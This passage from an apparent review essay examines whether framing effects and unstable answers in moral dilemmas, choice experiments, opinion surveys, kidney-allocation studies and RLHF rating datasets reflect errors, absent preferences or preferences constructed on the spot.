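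Slovic reports some evidence in its favour. Chu and Chu (1990) and Cox and Grether (1994) finally eliminated preference reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. *Subjective probability weighting and the discovered preference hypothesis* tested whether people who repeatedly face similar risky decisions come to treat probabilities more as standard theory recommends. They did when they saw the results of their decisions, but not with repetition alone.

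Consistency at the end of training doesn't show that the preference was there at the beginning. A person who is penalized for contradicting herself could invent a consistent ranking to avoid the penalty. The hypothesis makes a stronger prediction, that a person would reach the same preference from different starting points.

Ariely and colleagues tested something close to this in their noise experiments. They first asked people a question that mentioned either 10 cents or a dollar, then had them bid against each other in groups of six to eight to be paid for listening. Bids within each group grew more alike over nine rounds, but the 10-cent and dollar groups did not converge. Winners earned an average of 8 cents per noise in the 10-cent groups and 59 cents in the dollar groups. Trading also brought valuations of wine closer together in the Amsterdam experiment, where people's average distance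 from their group's mean fell from €2.06 to €1.64. Ioannidis and colleagues note that people may have been conforming, or using each other's bids to estimate the shop price. However, nine rounds of bidding over a noise give people little experience, and they may discover their preferences more successfully about things they care about and meet often.

Kahneman's own position was not entirely settled. Sugden (2024), in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, points out that in the original paper on prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky expected people to correct their departures from standard theory when they could, but Kahneman later rejected a similar argument from Plott.

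### Doing harm and allowing it

The philosopher Tamara Horowitz applied prospect theory to Quinn's rescues in *Philosophical Intuitions and Psychological Theory* (1998). Quinn used people's reactions to support the principle that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. Horowitz argued that the reactions have another explanation. In the first rescue, all six people will drown unless someone acts, so saving any of them seems a gain, and saving five seems a larger gain than saving one. In the second, the man on the road will live if the rescuer stays away, so his death seems a loss, while saving the five still seems a gain. People weigh losses more heavily than gains, so they object to driving over him.

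If this is right, the reactions depend on a choice of reference point, as they do in the disease problem. Nobody thinks the difference between "200 saved" and "400 die" matters morally, and Horowitz doubted that the corresponding difference between the rescues matters either. The intuition would then not support Quinn's principle.

Frances Kamm replied in the same year that the difference between harming and not aiding isn't the difference between a loss and a missed gain, because someone whom the rescuer leaves to drown also loses his life. The man on the road loses a life he would have kept without the rescuer's help, while the drowning person could have kept his only with that help. Kamm thinks this difference can matter morally.

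Her reply exposes a gap in the explanation. Everyone in both rescues is alive at the start, so with the simplest reference point, every death is a loss. Prospect theory predicts the usual reactions only if people treat those drowning as already lost and the trapped man as safe. That means sorting them by whether they need the rescuer's help, which is the distinction Quinn and Kamm consider important. People might set their reference points that way because they already see a moral difference.

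A more basic difference is that the two rescues, unlike the two versions of the disease problem, offer different options, since only the second involves killing someone. Judging them differently therefore doesn't violate description invariance. A direct test would change only the wording of the second rescue, for instance from "kill the man on the road" to "save the five". How to interpret a change in judgement would then depend on what makes such judgements true.

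### If moral facts are independent of what people think

Moral realists hold that there are facts about right and wrong that don't depend on anyone's attitudes. If the woman judges driving on to be permissible under "save" and wrong under "kill", at least one of her judgements is false, because the act is the same. On this view, framing effects are evidence that people are poor at detecting moral facts.

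Walter Sinnott-Armstrong developed this into an argument in *Framing Moral Intuitions* (2008). Many moral judgements change with the wording of a case or the order in which people hear cases, though neither affects what is right. Anyone who knows this has reason to doubt any particular intuition until she has evidence that it is reliable, and she would then no longer be relying on the intuition alone. Sinnott-Armstrong concluded that people are justified in trusting moral intuitions only when other beliefs support them, which is a weaker claim than that all moral intuitions are false.

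How much doubt is reasonable depends on how often frames change judgements, and a statistically significant effect can be small. In *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (2016), Joanna Demaree-Cotton reviewed the studies Sinnott-Armstrong relied on and estimated that a change of frame alters about one moral judgement in five on average. She argued that this is too few to show that moral intuitions in general are unreliable. The gap of 50 percentage points in the original disease problem is much larger than is typical.

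Her estimate could be too optimistic for two reasons. Comparing groups shows only the net change, so if some people switch in the opposite direction from the majority, more judgements depend on the frame than the difference between groups suggests. And a judgement that stays the same when the wording changes may still be wrong. On the other hand, if every act is either permissible or not, someone who switches is right under one of the two frames. So when both frames are equally common, a switching rate of one in five guarantees errors in only one judgement in ten. A defender of Quinn's principle also needs to know how stable people's reactions to Quinn's rescue cases are, which an average doesn't settle.

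### If value depends on attitudes

On idealised-attitude views, what is right or good depends on what people would approve of or want if they had the relevant information and thought clearly. Their actual answers are fallible evidence of those idealised attitudes, and the effect of a frame is noise that reflection should remove, much as market experience is supposed to do in Plott's hypothesis. The dispute between Horowitz and Kamm is then partly about how informed people would respond. The difference between the rescues matters if they would still care about it once they understood the role of the reference point, and doesn't matter otherwise. Experiments on how people reflect on their conflicting choices provide some evidence about this, though a few minutes in a laboratory fall well short of ideal conditions.

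Constructivists hold that moral truths come from a process of practical reasoning and don't exist apart from it. Some idealised-attitude views are close to this, and philosophers disagree about where to draw the line. Christine Korsgaard, whose constructivism follows Kant, holds that anyone who acts for reasons is committed to certain values, including the value of humanity. On her view, two people who reason well should agree about those values, whatever else they value at the start, so a frame that makes them disagree must have caused a mistake. Sharon Street, whose version follows Hume, holds that a person's reasons depend on what follows from that person's own values and the facts, so two people with different values can have different reasons without either making a mistake.

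Frames are a problem for views like Street's if they change the conclusions people reach on reflection. Suppose the woman first considers the man on the road, adopts the principle that one may not kill to save others, and revises her other judgements to fit it. Had she first considered the five, she might have adopted the principle that one should save as many as possible, and accepted that this meant killing the man. If she reasoned equally well each time, the theory needs some way of choosing between the results. A constructivist could appeal to the values the woman held before she heard either story, but on the absence reading those values may not settle the matter. The constructivist could also accept that what is right for the woman depends on which story she heard first, but then a storyteller could change what is right for her by changing the order. Or the constructivist could count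 as true only what the woman would accept however she reasoned, provided she reasoned well, and leave other questions without an answer.

That last response holds that some moral questions have no determinate answer, just as there may be no fact about whether a man of medium height is tall. Realists and defenders of idealised attitudes can accept indeterminacy too, so it isn't a rival to the other three views. It removes the assumption that one of two conflicting judgements must be false. If there is no fact about whether the rescuer may drive on, someone whose answer changes with the wording hasn't overlooked one, though she is mistaken if she thinks either answer is the only correct one.

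But framing effects alone can't show that a moral question is indeterminate, because people also waver over questions that have answers, such as which of two mortgages is cheaper. People who have considered both descriptions carefully and still can't decide would be better evidence. If they still couldn't decide after one option was changed to save six people instead of five, that would suggest that they hadn't regarded the original options as exactly equal. A realist could still reply that they had failed to find the answer, but on an idealised-attitude view there may be no answer to find if nothing in their values or the facts would lead them to decide.

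## Whether people regard their own frame-dependent choices as mistakes

Kahneman and Tversky believed that people who show framing effects would agree that something had gone wrong. They wrote in 1984 that people are typically puzzled to find they have given conflicting answers. Even after rereading the disease problem, they said, people want the sure programme under "saved" and the gamble under "die", but also want to answer both versions alike. Kahneman repeated the claim in his autobiography for the 2002 Nobel Prize. If he was right, the people who make these choices would themselves call them errors. But McKenzie and colleagues point out that the evidence offered was only anecdotal. Kahneman and Tversky did not report how many people they had asked, or how many called their answers a mistake.

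One way to test the claim is to show people their conflicting answers and see whether they change them. Slovic and Tversky had used a similar idea in 1974, called the understanding/acceptance principle, under which people will accept a truly rational rule of choice more as they understand it better. They credited the spirit of it to the statistician Leonard Savage, who had reversed one of his own preferences and written that he had corrected an error. McKenzie and colleagues note, as a difficulty for the principle, that researchers who understand these rules very well still disagree about them.

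### Asking whether the wording should matter

Frisch, in *True and Pseudo Framing Effects*, gave 31 psychology students nine pairs of problems, with the two problems in each pair separated. She then showed them each pair together and asked whether people should treat the two situations the same way or differently. In the disease problem, 65% of the students had answered the two versions differently, but only 10% said that the versions called for different treatment. So at least four in five of those who had answered differently did not say that the versions called for it.

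Frisch called this a true framing effect, and contrasted it with pseudo framing effects, where people answer differently and stand by the difference. For example, most students named different prices for a beer from a fancy hotel and a beer from a run-down grocery shop, and most thought they should. But a hotel and a grocery shop are different places, so the two versions describe different situations. Only two of the nine pairs clearly stated the same facts in different words. One was the disease problem, and the other presented a petrol price either as a surcharge for paying by credit card or as a discount for paying cash. Fewer students defended a difference on these two pairs than on any other, and none did for the petrol price.

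The 65% figure probably overstates how many students the wording affected. Students rated their leaning towards one programme on a ten-point scale, so a small random shift in a rating could count as a different answer. In the petrol problem, 23% answered the two versions differently even though the wording had no overall effect.

Frisch's later results were less favourable to Kahneman and Tversky. McKenzie and colleagues report that in a 1993 paper she looked only at people who had shown a framing effect in the disease problem. In one experiment, 69% of them said they should have treated the versions alike, and in another, only 47% did.

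Thinking harder about a single version of a problem doesn't seem to reduce framing effects. LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003), in *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, asked half their participants to justify their choices and measured how inclined each person was to think hard in general. Framing effects were no less common among people who had to justify their choices, or among those more inclined to think hard. Someone who has read only one version has no conflict to notice, however carefully she considers it.

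McKenzie and colleagues therefore gave people both versions, along with arguments about whether the difference mattered. In one experiment, a doctor could describe a treatment either as curing 80% of patients or as leaving 20% sick, and a pie chart showed that these were the same result. Participants read the case for description invariance, the case for information leakage, both, or neither. Just over half thought it was in the patient's interest to let the wording influence her, and the arguments made no significant difference.

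In another experiment, participants rated how lean some ground beef was compared with other beef on the market, once when it was labeled "85% lean" and once when it was labeled "15% fat". Of these participants, 45% gave two different ratings. The researchers then showed everyone the two versions side by side, explained that only the wording differed, and let them change their ratings. Only 15% of all participants did, so at most a third of those with conflicting ratings corrected them. Participants also judged how reasonable it was to rate the two versions differently, on a scale with a midpoint of 6. Those who had done so gave an average of 6.4, and the others gave 3.3. After everyone had read an argument for each side, these averages rose to 6.6 and 4.4, and only 2% changed their ratings of the beef.

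Both experiments count against the idea that everyone accepts description invariance once it is explained. But they used attribute frames, and someone with settled values can still respond to the information these frames convey. The disease problem is a better test of the error reading, and McKenzie and colleagues used a slightly modified version of it in a third experiment. Under the gain wording, 71% of participants chose the sure programme, compared with 55% under the loss wording, and about 20% of participants showed the effect individually. On a scale from −3 (unreasonable) to 3 (reasonable), those people rated responding differently to the two wordings at 1.3 on average, compared with 0.1 for everyone else. Neither the argument for description invariance nor the argument against it, which this time appealed to conflicting values, had much effect on the ratings.

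These results are hard to reconcile with the 10% in Frisch's first study, but the two studies asked different questions. A person can think it reasonable, meaning understandable, to respond differently and still think that she ought not to. People who have just given two answers also have a motive to defend them, and McKenzie and colleagues analysed only the 53% of participants who had passed a fairly hard question about the arguments. The experiment still shows that many people who understand the case for description invariance do not feel that it makes their own answers mistaken.

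A different approach is to put both wordings into one question. Two earlier studies, by McNeil and colleagues in 1988 and by Druckman in 2001, described the outcomes to some people as both lives saved and lives lost. These people's choices fell between those of the groups that saw only one wording. This gives no reason to think that either wording alone reveals what people really prefer.

### Letting people change their choices

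Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, studied revision on a larger scale. They had 596 Cornell students make hypothetical retirement investments, and presented the same investments in several ways. One screen might show an investment as two 50% chances in a row, and another as a single 25% chance. When a student's choices conflicted, the researchers put them side by side and asked whether the situations were different enough to justify different choices. If she thought the choices should match, she could keep whichever better represented her preference. She could also switch both choices or leave them in conflict.

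The researchers also asked this question about some pairs of choices that already agreed, to check whether people change their answers simply because someone questions them. The 237 students who took part in both of the study's sessions revised 46.0% of their conflicting pairs so that they agreed, but changed only 1.9% of the pairs that already agreed. Over the two sessions, the proportion of possible conflicts that occurred fell from 22.4% to 8.4%.

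The study tested six rules of this kind, and only some resemble description invariance. The closest is the rule that people should make the same choice whether the same odds are described in one stage or two. Students broke it 26.1% of the time at first and 8.9% at the end. But applying the rule takes some multiplication, so some students may have miscalculated. Anyone would count that as an error, and it would be little evidence about the disease problem, where the arithmetic is easy. Another rule was that a choice should not depend on whether the investor had turned down a safe option earlier. Violations of that rule did not decline, perhaps because some students expected to regret having given up the safe option.

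When students revised their choices, 45.7% of the reasons they gave were that they had made a mistake at first, as the error reading predicts. Another 38.4% were that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted, which sounds more like constructing a preference than recovering one. When they left a conflict in place, they most often said that the situations were different enough (56.8%) or that some of the options were equally good (24.9%).

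Benjamin and colleagues also looked for loops in students' preferences. When they found one, they invited the student to rank the investments or tick a box to decline. Students resolved 72.9% of the loops. When they declined, they said they didn't know which option they preferred in 45.6% of cases, and that the options were all equally good in only 15.0%. So for about one loop in eight, the student said she didn't know what she preferred. She may have had no preference, or she may not have finished working out what it was.

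The second session, two to four weeks after the first, tested whether the revisions had lasted. Students began it with fewer conflicts than at the start of the first session, but more than at the end of it. Each student's original choices in the two sessions agreed 68.1% of the time on average, and the revised choices 72.2%. Most students faced different sums of money the second time, but even among those who faced the same sums, agreement rose only from 72.5% to 77.7%. The students seem to have moved towards the same preferences each time, as Benjamin and colleagues conclude, but not very far. Revision increased agreement much more within a session than between sessions, as one would expect if some of the revised preferences were new.

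### Rules that people say they want to follow

In other recent experiments, people decide whether to endorse a rule before they have broken it. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, presented 110 people with six rules for choosing between gambles, including transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives but not description invariance. Participants could let a rule determine a later choice or make it themselves, with real money at stake. They accepted each rule about 85% of the time. They accepted its opposite, such as a rule that turned every transitive ranking into a loop, only about 10% of the time, so they weren't agreeing to whatever the experimenters offered.

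Participants then chose between gambles, and those who had accepted a rule broke it about as often as those who hadn't. When Nielsen and Rehbeck pointed out the conflicts, people changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of cases, dropped the rule in 13% and changed neither in 37%. In the few remaining cases, they did both or changed their choices in ways that still broke the rule.

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed these data rule by rule, allowing for each person having supplied several observations. They tested whether people changed their gambles to fit a standard rule more often than to fit its opposite. They found solid evidence of this only for transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. In a new online experiment on the second rule, with 451 people, participants who had accepted the rule and then broken it corrected 21%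 of their violations on average, compared with 7% for its opposite. The effect is therefore real for that rule, but smaller than in the laboratory. Another reason for caution is that 51% of the online participants accepted the opposite rule, which suggests that many of them were not reading closely.

Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may not notice when they break the more complicated rules, several of which involve mixing gambles. But people may also reject such a rule. The best-known example is independence, which holds that if you prefer one gamble to another, you should still prefer it after both have been mixed with the same third gamble. When Slovic and Tversky gave people arguments about this rule in 1974, few changed their choices, and Humphrey and Kruse have recently confirmed the result with larger samples. In an earlier study, however, MacCrimmon discussed several rules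 with business executives for about half an hour, and most of their choices then complied. Later researchers suspected that the discussion had steered the executives.

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2024), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, ran a similar experiment with 349 people in Bonn, but looked as hard for intentional violations as for mistakes. They counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up accepting the rule and changing her choices to fit it, and as intentional if she ended up rejecting the rule and still breaking it. In the two main groups, about 70% of the violations that fit either definition were intentional.

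One of their four rules, which they called consistency, comes close to description invariance. It requires people to treat two gambles alike if they offer the same sums with the same probabilities, even if the layout changes which sums a person would win or miss in the same draw. Intentional violations of this rule clearly outnumbered mistakes. But the layout changes what someone would have won by choosing differently, so a person who dislikes regret has a reason to care about it that the student in the disease problem lacks.

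A third group of 112 people saw the gambles in the format Nielsen and Rehbeck used. The table compares what people in the two studies did after accepting a rule and then breaking it. Branch independence is the rule that if two gambles share an outcome with the same probability, replacing that outcome with the same new one in both gambles should not change which gamble a person chooses.

| Rule | Study | Changed gambles to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
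|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | Nielsen and Rehbeck | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Transitivity | Herweg and colleagues | 0% | 31% | 64% |
| Branch independence | Nielsen and Rehbeck | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Branch independence | Herweg and colleagues | 15% | 32% | 53% |

Each row covers only 22 to 42 violations, but the differences are large. Herweg and colleagues had called the rules "choice assistants", avoided telling people their choices were inconsistent, and let them review all the choices related to a rule at once. They also used different gambles and wrote in German, so it is unclear which change mattered. In any case, a revision rate that depends this much on the procedure cannot directly measure how many people had an underlying preference.

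### What a revision can show

A person who revises her answers may have noticed that one of them went against what she wanted all along. But someone who had no preference might revise too, since she loses nothing by settling on one programme and consistency can protect her in later trades.

She may also revise to please the experimenter or to avoid looking inconsistent. Benjamin and colleagues' check on pairs that already agreed doesn't rule this out, because someone who wants to look consistent has no reason to change answers that already agree. Only about 1% of the reasons their students gave for revising were that they had chosen what they thought the experimenters wanted, but people may not recognise or admit such a motive. The opposite rules in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment are a better check. People who had accepted one of these unappealing rules and then broken it changed their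 gambles to fit it in 20% of cases. In a follow-up online experiment with 500 people, participants changed their gambles equally often to fit independence and to fit its opposite, in 31% of cases each. So people sometimes revise just to follow whatever rule is on the screen.

Leaving a conflict in place is just as ambiguous. A person may have considered the difference and endorsed it, not understood the conflict, or been tired. In another version of Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, people had to pay a dollar to keep a choice for themselves, so they accepted more rules and faced more conflicts. They left 33% of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity and 65% at the last, which suggests fatigue.

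Better reasoning does not clearly lead to more acceptance either. In the online experiment, people who scored below average on a test of careful reasoning changed their gambles to fit independence about twice as often as they dropped the rule. People who scored above average did each about equally often. This is only a correlation for one disputed rule, but it is the opposite of what one would expect from the understanding/acceptance principle.

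### How much one revision should count

Suppose a student chooses the sure programme under "saved" and the gamble under "die", sees her two answers together, and decides on the sure programme for both. The more likely this revision is on the error reading than on the absence reading, the more strongly it supports the error reading. No experiment has measured these probabilities, so any numbers given here are invented.

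Suppose the probability that she would revise is 60% if she had an underlying preference and 40% if she had none. Even with a preference, she might not revise because she is tired or misses the conflict. Without one, she might still revise because she loses nothing by settling on one answer and it looks better. Her revision is then 1.5 times as likely on the error reading. A reader who began by thinking the two readings equally likely should now give the error reading a probability of 60%. If she had refused to revise, that probability would have fallen to 40%. If the chance of revising without a preference were 55%, her revision would raise the probability of the error reading only to about 52%.

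The factor of 1.5 also can't be applied separately to every participant who revises. If the procedure pushes people to be consistent, it pushes all of them, so a tenth revision adds much less evidence than the first. Multiplying the factor across ten revisions would ignore this and favour the error reading by almost 58 to 1.

The student's choice weeks later would be more informative. Suppose she then reads only the "die" version, which had led her to the gamble, and chooses the sure programme. Given her earlier revision, suppose the probability of this choice is 80% if she had an underlying preference and 30% if she did not and the wording can still sway her. Together with the revision, this choice would favour the error reading by 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. But the assumed 80% chance of choosing the sure programme may be too high. Kahneman and Tversky compared framing effects to perceptual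 illusions, which persist after people learn about them, so she might return to the gamble even if she had an underlying preference. If her chance of resisting it were only 50%, the two observations together would favour the error reading by 2.5 to 1, or about 71%.

Researchers could also vary which wording people see last before revising their choices. Someone with an underlying preference should choose the same programme either way, but someone without one might choose whichever programme the last wording favoured.

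Researchers could also test small improvements once she has seen both wordings, by varying how many people the sure programme saves and finding the number at which she switches to the gamble. If she has an underlying preference and has learned to ignore the wording, that number should be roughly the same under "saved" and "die", and should stay roughly the same a month later. If she has no preference, she should say she can't choose, or keep following the wording, over a wide range of numbers.

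## Unstable answers in opinion surveys and in AI training data

Someone who chooses the sure programme under "saved" and the gamble under "die" may be responding to the wording, but she might have changed her answer even if she had read the same version twice. To tell which, researchers need to know how often people change their answers to an identical question. Political scientists have collected evidence on this since the 1940s. More recently, AI researchers have begun to study it in the human judgements they use to train their systems.

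### People who answer without an opinion

In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse studied Americans who had answered the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On several issues, a person's answer in one interview poorly predicted their answer in the next. On one question, about leaving housing and electric power to private business, answers four years apart agreed about as well as answers two years apart. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the answers four years apart should have agreed less.

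That pattern suggests that some people have firm opinions and always give the same answer, while the rest answer as if tossing a coin. Converse called the second group's answers non-attitudes, because the people giving them have no opinion on the question. The absence reading is correct for those people.

### Mixed considerations or bad questions

John Zaller explained the instability differently in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). He argued that people have plenty of thoughts about politics, which he called considerations, but that these often conflict. People answer a question from whichever considerations come to mind. Suppose a woman holds ten considerations about public spending, seven of them in favour of more, and answers from the first one she thinks of. She will favour more spending 70% of the time. If asked twice, she will give different answers 42% of the time (2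 × 0.7 × 0.3), even though her considerations haven't changed.

This account also predicts framing effects, because wording can bring some considerations to mind more readily than others. A frame might even make answers steadier. *Group Differences in Opinion Instability and Measurement Errors* (2023) cites findings that people choose easily when the wording connects an issue to one of their core values. But an answer that is steady under one frame could still differ under another.

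Others attribute the instability to the questions. Someone with a fixed opinion may give different answers to a vague question, or be unsure where her opinion belongs on a scale. These errors should largely cancel out when researchers average her answers to many questions on the same subject. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008) found in *The Strength of Issues* that such averages become steadily more stable as the number of questions grows, and can be nearly as stable as people's party loyalties.

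This is good evidence that most people are not answering at random on everything. But Zaller's account also predicts a steady average, since averaging over many considerations produces one. A steady average also doesn't imply that someone has a preference on each question that goes into it. For example, a person can reliably lean towards more government and have no view about who should build power stations.

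If flawed questions caused the instability, answers should be about equally unstable among well-informed and poorly informed people, but if non-attitudes were common, the poorly informed should give less stable answers. Some studies find little difference between the groups, and the differences that other studies find are often small.

### Randomness in the person

Jenke and King (2026) report in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability* that across 53 surveys, an average of 23.0% of people changed their answer when asked the same two-option question again. They argue that neither non-attitudes nor bad questions explain most of this. The surveys usually described two imaginary election candidates, asked people to choose one, and repeated the question a few screens later. People had no time to learn anything new in between, and they didn't seem to notice the repetition. None of the 9,472 people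 in an earlier study with this design mentioned it. In a survey from 1948, between 11% and 33% of people changed their reported vote within a month.

If 23% of people change their answer when asked twice, there could be very different reasons. Perhaps 46% of people choose either answer with equal probability and the rest always give the same one, or perhaps everyone has a usual answer and gives it 87% of the time. Asking twice can't distinguish these cases, but asking four times could. In the first case, about 17% of people would give each answer twice, compared with 8% in the second.

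Jenke and King tested whether bad questions caused the unstable answers by randomly assigning people to older questions from a large American election survey or to improved versions of them. In four comparisons, the improvements made no clear difference to stability. An improved wording can change which answer people give without making them more likely to repeat it. For example, Jenke and King suggest that adding the word "baby" to a question about abortion might produce many more pro-life answers without changing stability.

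They also tested Zaller's idea by asking some people the same preliminary question before both presentations, so that similar considerations would come to mind each time. The preliminary questions influenced people's answers but didn't make them more stable. This suggests that changes in the preliminary question cause little of the instability. The experiment is a weaker test of Zaller's account as a whole, because a person can think of different things after reading the same question.

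Jenke and King attribute unstable answers to "intrinsic human stochasticity", a randomness in people's decisions that no improvement to the question would remove. In one experiment, they told people that candidate A had a three in four chance of being better for them and the country, and candidate B a one in four chance. People then voted for four separate offices. Choosing A every time gives the best chance of getting the better candidate for each office, but 45% mixed their votes. Across eight such experiments, the average was 50.5%. Some people may have been hedging, so as not to back the wrong candidate for every office. Still, the experiments show that people can know which option is more likely to be better and vary their answers anyway, so an unstable answer does not prove that a person has no preference.

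The experiments don't show that people had preferences in the other surveys. Jenke and King's case against non-attitudes relies mainly on earlier research, which finds that people's opinions form systematic patterns and that attempts to persuade them usually fail. Their mathematical model also defines a preference as a fixed fact about which of two options is better for a person, even if she is unsure which. This leaves out people whose values rank neither option above the other, as might happen with two imaginary candidates who have different strengths. Jenke and King also accept that a lasting opinion and a judgement formed on the spot from Zaller's considerations could produce the same answers.

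Carelessness explains part of the instability. When Jenke and King gave people two seconds to answer, about half changed their answer, as they would if they answered by coin toss. With six seconds, 26% did. But among people who took ten seconds or more, the rate stayed at about 22% however long they spent.

### Choosing who gets a kidney

Some researchers want AI systems that help allocate donated kidneys to reflect the public's moral views, which they learn by asking people to choose between patients. These surveys usually ask each question once. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) repeated some questions up to twenty times, in ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two studies, they analysed answers from 52 people, who made 60 choices in each session. Six pairs of patients recurred, with the order of the patients and their features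 shuffled.

Three of these pairs were easy, and people gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time. The other three involved harder trade-offs, and people gave their usual answer between 86% and 88% of the time. In one of the hard pairs, the first patient stood to gain 10 years of life, had waited five years and had an elderly dependent, while the second stood to gain 20 years, had waited three and had no dependents.

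Boerstler and colleagues also estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature and used the weights to score the two patients. The closer the two scores, the less stable the person's choice tended to be. The researchers say this instability may come from weak preferences, indifference or passing circumstances, such as who else was in the room.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a similar study with more people and analysed the 404 who completed at least three of its five sessions. On average, people departed from their usual answer to an identical case 6% to 20% of the time, and more often on harder cases. These figures aren't directly comparable with Jenke and King's 23%, which is how often two answers differ. Someone who departs from her usual answer 20% of the time will answer differently on two occasions about 32% of the time (2 × 0.2 ×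 0.8).

Carelessness does not fully explain the instability here either. Everyone in the analysis had passed the attention checks, and people who took longer gave slightly less stable answers. This is compatible with Jenke and King's finding about rushed answers, because people may change their answers either when they barely read a question or when they find it hard.

Keswani and colleagues then looked for changes in how people decided. They fitted a model to each person's choices in each session, and models from sessions further apart tended to agree slightly less. The 147 people with the most stable answers and models relied more and more on the features they considered most important. Another 153, whose answers and models were both unstable, kept changing how much weight they gave to each feature. When a neural network was trained on some of a person's choices to predict the rest, its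 error rate was 16 percentage points higher for this unstable group.

Keswani and colleagues suggest several explanations. People who came to use fewer features might have settled on a considered view, or they might have been getting tired. People who kept shifting might have been answering noisily or thinking through each case afresh, or their preferences might not have been "well-formed yet". The paper concludes that researchers can't tell from choices alone which explanation is right for a given person, and should also ask people for their reasons.

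The scoring models make an absent preference especially hard to detect. They give every patient a single number, so a pair that someone can't rank looks like a pair she considers almost equal. The small-improvement test could help distinguish the two cases. Researchers would repeat a hard case with an extra year of life for one patient, then two, and so on, and check how soon the choice became steady.

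### How human ratings train language models

Developers train language models partly on human judgements, in a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two responses to the same prompt or give a single response a score. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these judgements. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Any regular pattern in the judgements can therefore influence the language model, whether or not it reflects what the raters wanted.

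Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should find out whether ratings express preferences before deciding how to combine the ratings. They divide ratings into four types and illustrate the types with PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot replies. In 136 of 683 pairs of very similar items (19.9%), the same person's two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In 44 of those 136 pairs, the prompt, the reply and the model were identical.

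| Type of rating | What lies behind it | Example from PRISM | Number of the 44 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | A friendly reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | A judgement based on whatever stands out at the time | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artefact | Confusion or inattention | A reply that only repeated the user's words, scored 47 and 1 | 4 |
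| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though in this case an unsettled one | A reply agreeing with a political opinion about insurrection, scored 63 and 85 | 1 |

These counts don't show how common non-attitudes are in PRISM, because Ghafouri and colleagues classified only cases where someone had given an identical item two different scores. The classification also depends heavily on their view of the content. They generally called a case a non-attitude if they could think of no plausible preference about the item, and a constructed preference if they could see more than one reasonable way to judge it. They acknowledge that an extreme non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can look the same.

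The greeting is also weak evidence about values, because a rater might be sure that "Hi there! How can I help you today?" is a good reply without knowing what score to give it. Similarly, the business students knew which keyboard or trackball they wanted but not what it was worth in dollars.

To sort ratings more systematically, Ghafouri and colleagues propose four tests of consistency:

- A rater who scores the same item differently on another occasion may have a non-attitude.
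- If her score changes when only the wording does, she may have constructed a preference.
- A choice between two responses that depends on their order suggests carelessness.
- Conflicting ratings of items that involve the same value suggest that she has no coherent position, or one that is still forming.

None of these would detect a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" when the researchers meant "informative".

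### What happened when the wording changed

For the wording test, Ghafouri and colleagues used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. They chose three pairs of prompts that they judged to make the same request in different words.

| Subject of the two prompts | Average harm ratings | People whose ratings differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
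| The education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding security flaws in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

Across the three pairs, 16.7% of the differences exceeded 30 points. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute any difference between equivalent prompts to the wording, but their own PRISM cases show people changing their scores when nothing is different. Nobody in PluriHarms rated an identical prompt twice, so there is no way to tell how many of the differences above 30 points would have appeared without a change in wording.

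The average ratings show a clear effect of wording only for the reactor pair. In the security pair, almost as many people rated the two prompts very differently, but the differences roughly cancelled out. Even the reactor prompts may not be equivalent. One asks how to increase reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms, and the other asks for a plan to maximise power output. A reader might reasonably suspect sabotage in the first case and reckless management in the second.

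Ghafouri and colleagues also ran a small survey in which 15 people rated two pairs of reworded prompts for harm. The average rating shifted by 17.7 points per pair, and the shift was statistically significant for only one pair. Two participants, about 13%, changed a rating by 15 points or more. These figures are hard to reconcile. Only one pair shifted by more than 15 points, so its shift must have been over 20, which is barely possible if the other 13 people moved by less than 15. The survey is too small to show how common such effects are.

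In PluriHarms, people with above-average inconsistency rated prompts 13.2 points less harmful on average than others did. Removing the highly inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Averaging over more raters would therefore not cancel out the effect of inconsistency in these data.

The result does not show that the new verdicts are better. Removing the same number of raters at random would also flip some close votes. People who rate most prompts near 100 have little room to vary, so a strict rater may look more consistent simply because of the scale. If permissive raters tend to be less consistent, removing inconsistent raters also removes some real disagreement about harm. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether such filtering would improve the resulting reward models.

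### Whether a real preference has to survive rewording

In their formal account, Ghafouri and colleagues suppose that a rater either has a preference about an item or has none. If she has one, her responses to two differently worded versions of the same question should almost always match. Stability across wordings is thus part of what they mean by a genuine preference.

This rules out the frame-indexed reading by definition. Agamemnon would not count as having a genuine preference under each description, no matter how carefully he had thought about the sacrifice or how often he repeated both preferences. The frame-indexed reading may be wrong about him, but ratings can't show that if the definition has already excluded it.

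Elsewhere, Ghafouri and colleagues are less strict. They distinguish responses that contain no information about values from those that are informative as long as the wording stays fixed. The second kind could express a frame-indexed preference. But they also list surface wording among the things a model should not learn from, and so assume that wording is never part of what people value.

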